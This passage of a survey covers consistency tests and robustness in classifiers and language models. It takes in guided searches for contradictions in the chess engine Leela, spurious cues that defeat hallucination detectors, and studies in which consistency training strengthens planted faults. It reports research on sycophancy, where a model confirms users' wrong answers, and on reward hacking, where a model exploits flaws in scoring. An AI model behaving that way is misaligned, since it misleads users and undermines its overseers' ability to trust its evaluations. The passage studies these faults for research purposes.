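The researchers first generated positions at random and recorded the largest difference in rating among the rotated and mirrored versions of each. They then ran a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that gradually alters its candidates, three times to look for positions with the largest differences. The table shows the share of positions with a difference above each threshold for the strongest version of Leela in this comparison.

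| Difference in rating | Random positions (%) | Guided search, range over three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0 | 8.5–8.9 |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8 | 3.7–3.8 |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.9–1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.08–0.2 |

Fluri and colleagues report that the guided search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. That figure comes from the first run and counts only differences above 0.75. In the second run, the factor was about 20 for the same threshold. Both factors are imprecise because the percentages are very small and heavily rounded. Random sampling found more failures when all differences above 0.05 were counted, but the researchers had designed the guided search to find severe contradictions.

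The guided search does not show how often Leela contradicts itself in ordinary play, because the algorithm chose the positions. A separate test on 400,000 positions from a database of games gives a better estimate. When the researchers swapped the two players' pieces, which should not matter either, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4 percent of positions. Rare failures can still be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent, but lowered it to zero after Black played the move Leela had recommended. The move was a blunder that gave White a chance to checkmate.

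Random sampling becomes less practical as failures become rarer. If one edit in 10,000 exposes a fault, a tester who tries 100 random edits has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. Making the chess engine Leela stronger by letting it examine eight times as many continuations reduced its failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues expect that some faults in future models will be so rare that only a guided search can find them. Their legal experiment suggests that guided search also helps with text, since rewording the fact that the classifier attended to most flipped its decision much more often than rewording a random fact.

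### Too much invariance

A classifier can also keep its answer when it should change it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues studied image classifiers trained to resist small changes to the pixels, in some cases with a mathematical guarantee. The researchers stayed within the limits the classifiers were trained to resist, but changed what people saw in the image. The classifiers kept their old answers, which were now wrong. The training that protected them from being misled by small changes had made them more likely to miss changes that mattered.

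The same thing could happen with text if a developer trains a classifier on attacks that change the correct label, such as the one that replaced "riveting" with "baffling". A classifier that learns to keep the label "positive" after this edit will do better on tests with the same faulty edits, but it will have learned to ignore a real difference in meaning. This may be why training on TextFooler's examples made RoBERTa less consistent on film reviews in Jang and colleagues' tests.

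### Repeating a wrong answer

A spurious cue can itself make a model consistent. This matters for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. One method is to ask the model the same question several times and distrust its answer if the replies vary. Unlike the consistency tests described so far, this method does not change the input.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, planted a cue in the training data of small language models to see whether several kinds of hallucination detector would still work. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as the birth city, and otherwise the attribute was random.

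The researchers then asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of other people they invented by changing middle names. The detectors had to separate true answers from hallucinations, using signals such as the model's word probabilities or its internal activations. Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but most failed when ρ was 0.9. The same happened with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on ordinary text. Training models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as the cue became stronger, and models with a billion parameters had the same problem.

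A simplified mathematical model in the paper helps explain why. In one region of the input space, the label is 1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, so the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A learner that generalises well will output a value close to 0.98 for every input in this region, including inputs it was not trained on. A detector that accepts every output above a threshold of, say, 0.9 will therefore accept the learner's outputs for new inputs as readily as those for familiar ones.

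Repeating the question may not expose a spurious cue. If a model gives the answer suggested by the surname with probability 0.99 each time, it will give that answer ten times in a row in about 90 percent of cases.

The researchers tested repetition outside the planted-cue experiment, using existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, and factual questions from a dataset called SimpleQA. They asked each question ten times and measured how often the most common answer occurred. They could not control the cues in these models' training data, so they used Wikipedia to estimate how closely the people and things in a question were associated with those in the answer. Their measure was the number of articles that mention both, divided by the number that mention at least one.

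The models gave more consistent answers when the association was stronger. In one example, a model was asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On the Wikipedia measure, "computer scientist" is about eight times as strongly associated with the wrong answer as with the right one.

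This is weaker evidence than the surname experiment. Two things that often appear together on Wikipedia may also be well documented, and a model should answer more consistently about facts it has learned well. The example is a plausible case of a spurious cue, but nobody tested whether removing the words "computer scientist" changed the answer.

A consistency test that changed the surname could have exposed the planted cue. The correct answer for every made-up person is "I don't know", so changing the surname should not change the answer. When the cue was strong, the models tended to answer with whatever attribute the researchers had assigned to the surname. Comparing answers for different surnames would therefore have revealed many violations, even if a model always gave the same answer to the same question.

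### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training encourages a model to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated attempts. It usually takes its targets from the model's own outputs, so it needs few or no human labels. If consistency were a reliable sign of a correct answer, this training should make the model rely less on spurious cues.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to have a particular fault, then applied consistency training and measured whether the fault became more or less common.

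In one experiment, the fault was relying on the word "ambiance" in restaurant reviews. Reviews that mentioned it tended to have scores of 3 or 4 in the training data, and the researchers reversed this relationship in the test data. Five of the training methods had the model write new training targets, such as by picking the most probable of three answers or revising a first draft. The fault became less common in about half of 173 runs, as one would expect if the training had no systematic effect.

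The other two methods train the model on pairs of prompts, one with a biasing cue and one without. Training it to give the same output for both prompts reduced the fault by 13.2 percentage points on average, while training it to have the same internal activations for both increased the fault by 9.5 points. Each figure comes from 20 runs, and neither result was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

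The name rule example suggests why the first five methods did so little. Answering again or revising a draft does not remove "ambiance" from the review. A model that relies on the word can give the same score every time, and training on that score does not penalize this reliance. Paired prompts should be more likely to work because they vary the cue, but the two methods had opposite results, so this is uncertain.

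Another planted fault was sycophancy, which also came from a cue that was reliable only in the training data. In training, users proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the model confirmed their answers, which were always correct. In the test, users proposed wrong answers. A model that had learned to confirm whatever the user proposed would have done perfectly in training but failed the test.

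Consistency training mostly made models more prone to agreeing with the user. This fault became less common in only 25 percent of 174 runs, and training that matched the models' internal activations increased it by 18.8 points on average. But the same method reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, in all 20 runs, by an average of 55.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens unstable ones. Agreeing with the user is a simple habit that persists through many changes to the prompt, whereas the models' ways of cheating varied a lot.

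The explanation is plausible, but training on self-written answers also had other effects. As a control, the researchers trained models on one answer per prompt, without choosing among several or revising it. Reward hacking still fell in 70 percent of runs, so some of that improvement had little to do with consistency. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points in the control but rose by 7.8 points when the model revised its drafts, which supports the idea that revision strengthened the tendency to agree.

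These results may not carry over to finished products. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in base models but had almost no average effect in versions already trained to follow instructions. The faults were also artificial, and language models judged many of the answers. Still, the results are good evidence that a model can become more consistent without relying less on a cue.

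### Filtering the training data

If vulnerability to attacks and reliance on spurious cues had the same cause, removing the cues should make a classifier harder to attack. Sachdeva (2021) examined this for NLI in a master's thesis, *We Need to Talk About Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*. He used AFLite, which removes training examples that are easy for simple classifiers, on the theory that many of them are easy because of spurious cues.

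He trained BERT on 92,000 SNLI examples that AFLite had kept, on a random sample of the same size, and on a "repaired" set in which examples were altered by an adversarial attack rather than discarded by AFLite. He then tested each classifier on texts with six kinds of automatic edit, such as swapped letters and synonyms. He also counted how many attempts a separate attack needed before it first succeeded.

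| Training data | Accuracy on edited texts (%) | Attempts before the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by AFLite | 64.2 | 9.1 |
| Random sample | 75.2 | 12.7 |
| Repaired | 74.3 | 23.0 |

Filtering seems to have made BERT easier to attack. However, the drop in accuracy on edited texts does not show that the edits did more damage, because a classifier that does worse on ordinary text will usually do worse on edited text too. In another experiment, BERT got only 68.1 percent of an unedited, filtered SNLI test right when trained on 90,000 filtered examples, compared with 86.6 percent when trained on 90,000 of the examples that AFLite had removed. The number of attempts is better evidence, though a less confident classifier may change its answer more easily.

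Filtering improved accuracy on data from other sources. RoBERTa averaged 65.8 percent on ten such tests after training on 182,000 filtered examples, compared with 55.7 percent after training on a random sample of the same size. Most of the gain came from the three HANS tests, where the average rose from 30.0 to 59.6 percent. On the other seven, it rose from 66.7 to 68.4 percent. The HANS tests used only non-entailed pairs, so a classifier could also improve by answering "entailment" less often on all pairs. Ruling this out would require results on entailed pairs.

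The gain on HANS and the loss of resistance to attacks also come from different models and different amounts of data, so they don't show that a single classifier must trade one for the other. Results with the repaired data are evidence against such a trade-off. BERT was harder to attack after training on the repaired data than on the filtered data, and its average on data from other sources was 2.7 points higher. Some of the extra resistance is expected because BERT had trained on attacked texts.

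### Training against attacks

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that training a classifier to resist adversarial attacks tends to make it rely more on spurious cues. Their evidence comes from images, where backgrounds often serve as cues.

An example with two features illustrates their explanation. A model predicts a number from the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is real evidence and x₂ is a spurious cue that nearly always has the same value. An attacker can change the two features by d₁ and d₂, provided that √(d₁² + d₂²) is at most ε. The attacker can then shift the prediction by up to

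ε · √(w₁² + w₂²).

If the model gives the real evidence a weight of 1 and the cue a weight of 0, the attack can shift its output by at most ε. If it gives both features a weight of 0.5, its predictions on ordinary inputs hardly change, but the largest shift falls to 0.71ε. Training against this attack therefore pushes the model toward using the cue.

The result depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the weighted sum can shift by at most ε · (|w₁| + |w₂|), which is ε for either choice of weights. Using the cue then helps only if it has a larger range than the real evidence, because a change of a given size matters less to a feature with a larger range.

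Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained classifiers relied more on backgrounds. They also did worse than their ordinary accuracy would suggest on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed at home in unusual positions and settings. They showed no extra drop on images with noise or blur, which affect the object and the background alike. ObjectNet also varies the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, so its results alone could not show that backgrounds caused the drop, but the other tests measured reliance on backgrounds more directly.

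A similar trade-off could arise in text. If a synonym attack can change words of praise but not names, a sentiment classifier becomes harder to attack by giving more weight to the director's name. The name rule is the extreme case, and the attack never succeeds against it. But the image experiments do not show that training on text attacks has this effect, because word swaps differ from small changes to pixels in many ways. The ANLI results show only that training on adversarial text does not always remove a cue, since it barely improved RoBERTa's accuracy on the hard part of SNLI.

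### Attacks and accidents

Even when edits are valid, the smallest one that changes a classifier's answer may poorly predict how the classifier will behave in use. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, distinguish attacks from accidental changes such as noise, measurement errors and mistakes in data processing. Their examples are classifying iris flowers, classifying radar signals and forecasting fog at an airport, so none of them involves text.

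An attack looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, this means minimising the distance d(x′, x) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). For accidental changes, the relevant quantity is instead

P[f(x + e) ≠ f(x)],

where e is a random error drawn from a distribution that reflects what happens in practice. A prediction can have a dangerous input very close by that almost never occurs, while another has none so close but many slightly further away.

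An attack that looks for the smallest edit can also misjudge which predictions are most likely to fail when users make typing errors. Suppose that in one review, a single unusual error changes the classifier's answer, but no other error does. In a second review, no single error changes the answer, but a third of all pairs of errors do. The attack will rate the first prediction as more fragile. But if users often make two errors and hardly ever make the unusual one, the second prediction is more likely to fail.

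Like average consistency, Scher and Trügler's measure compares the model's answers with each other and does not require the correct label. They give the example of an insurance company that rejects an applicant and wants to show that slightly different details would not have changed the decision. Such a check could show that the decision is stable, but not that it is right.

Researchers estimate the probability that a random error changes a prediction by drawing many such errors and counting how often the prediction changes. They note that this is practical only for inputs with few dimensions. For text, a tester would have to settle for a sample of realistic edits, such as spelling mistakes copied from users' messages in proportion to how often they occur. A company worried about spammers would still need to search for edits that change the prediction, because a spammer can choose the one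 edit that gets through.
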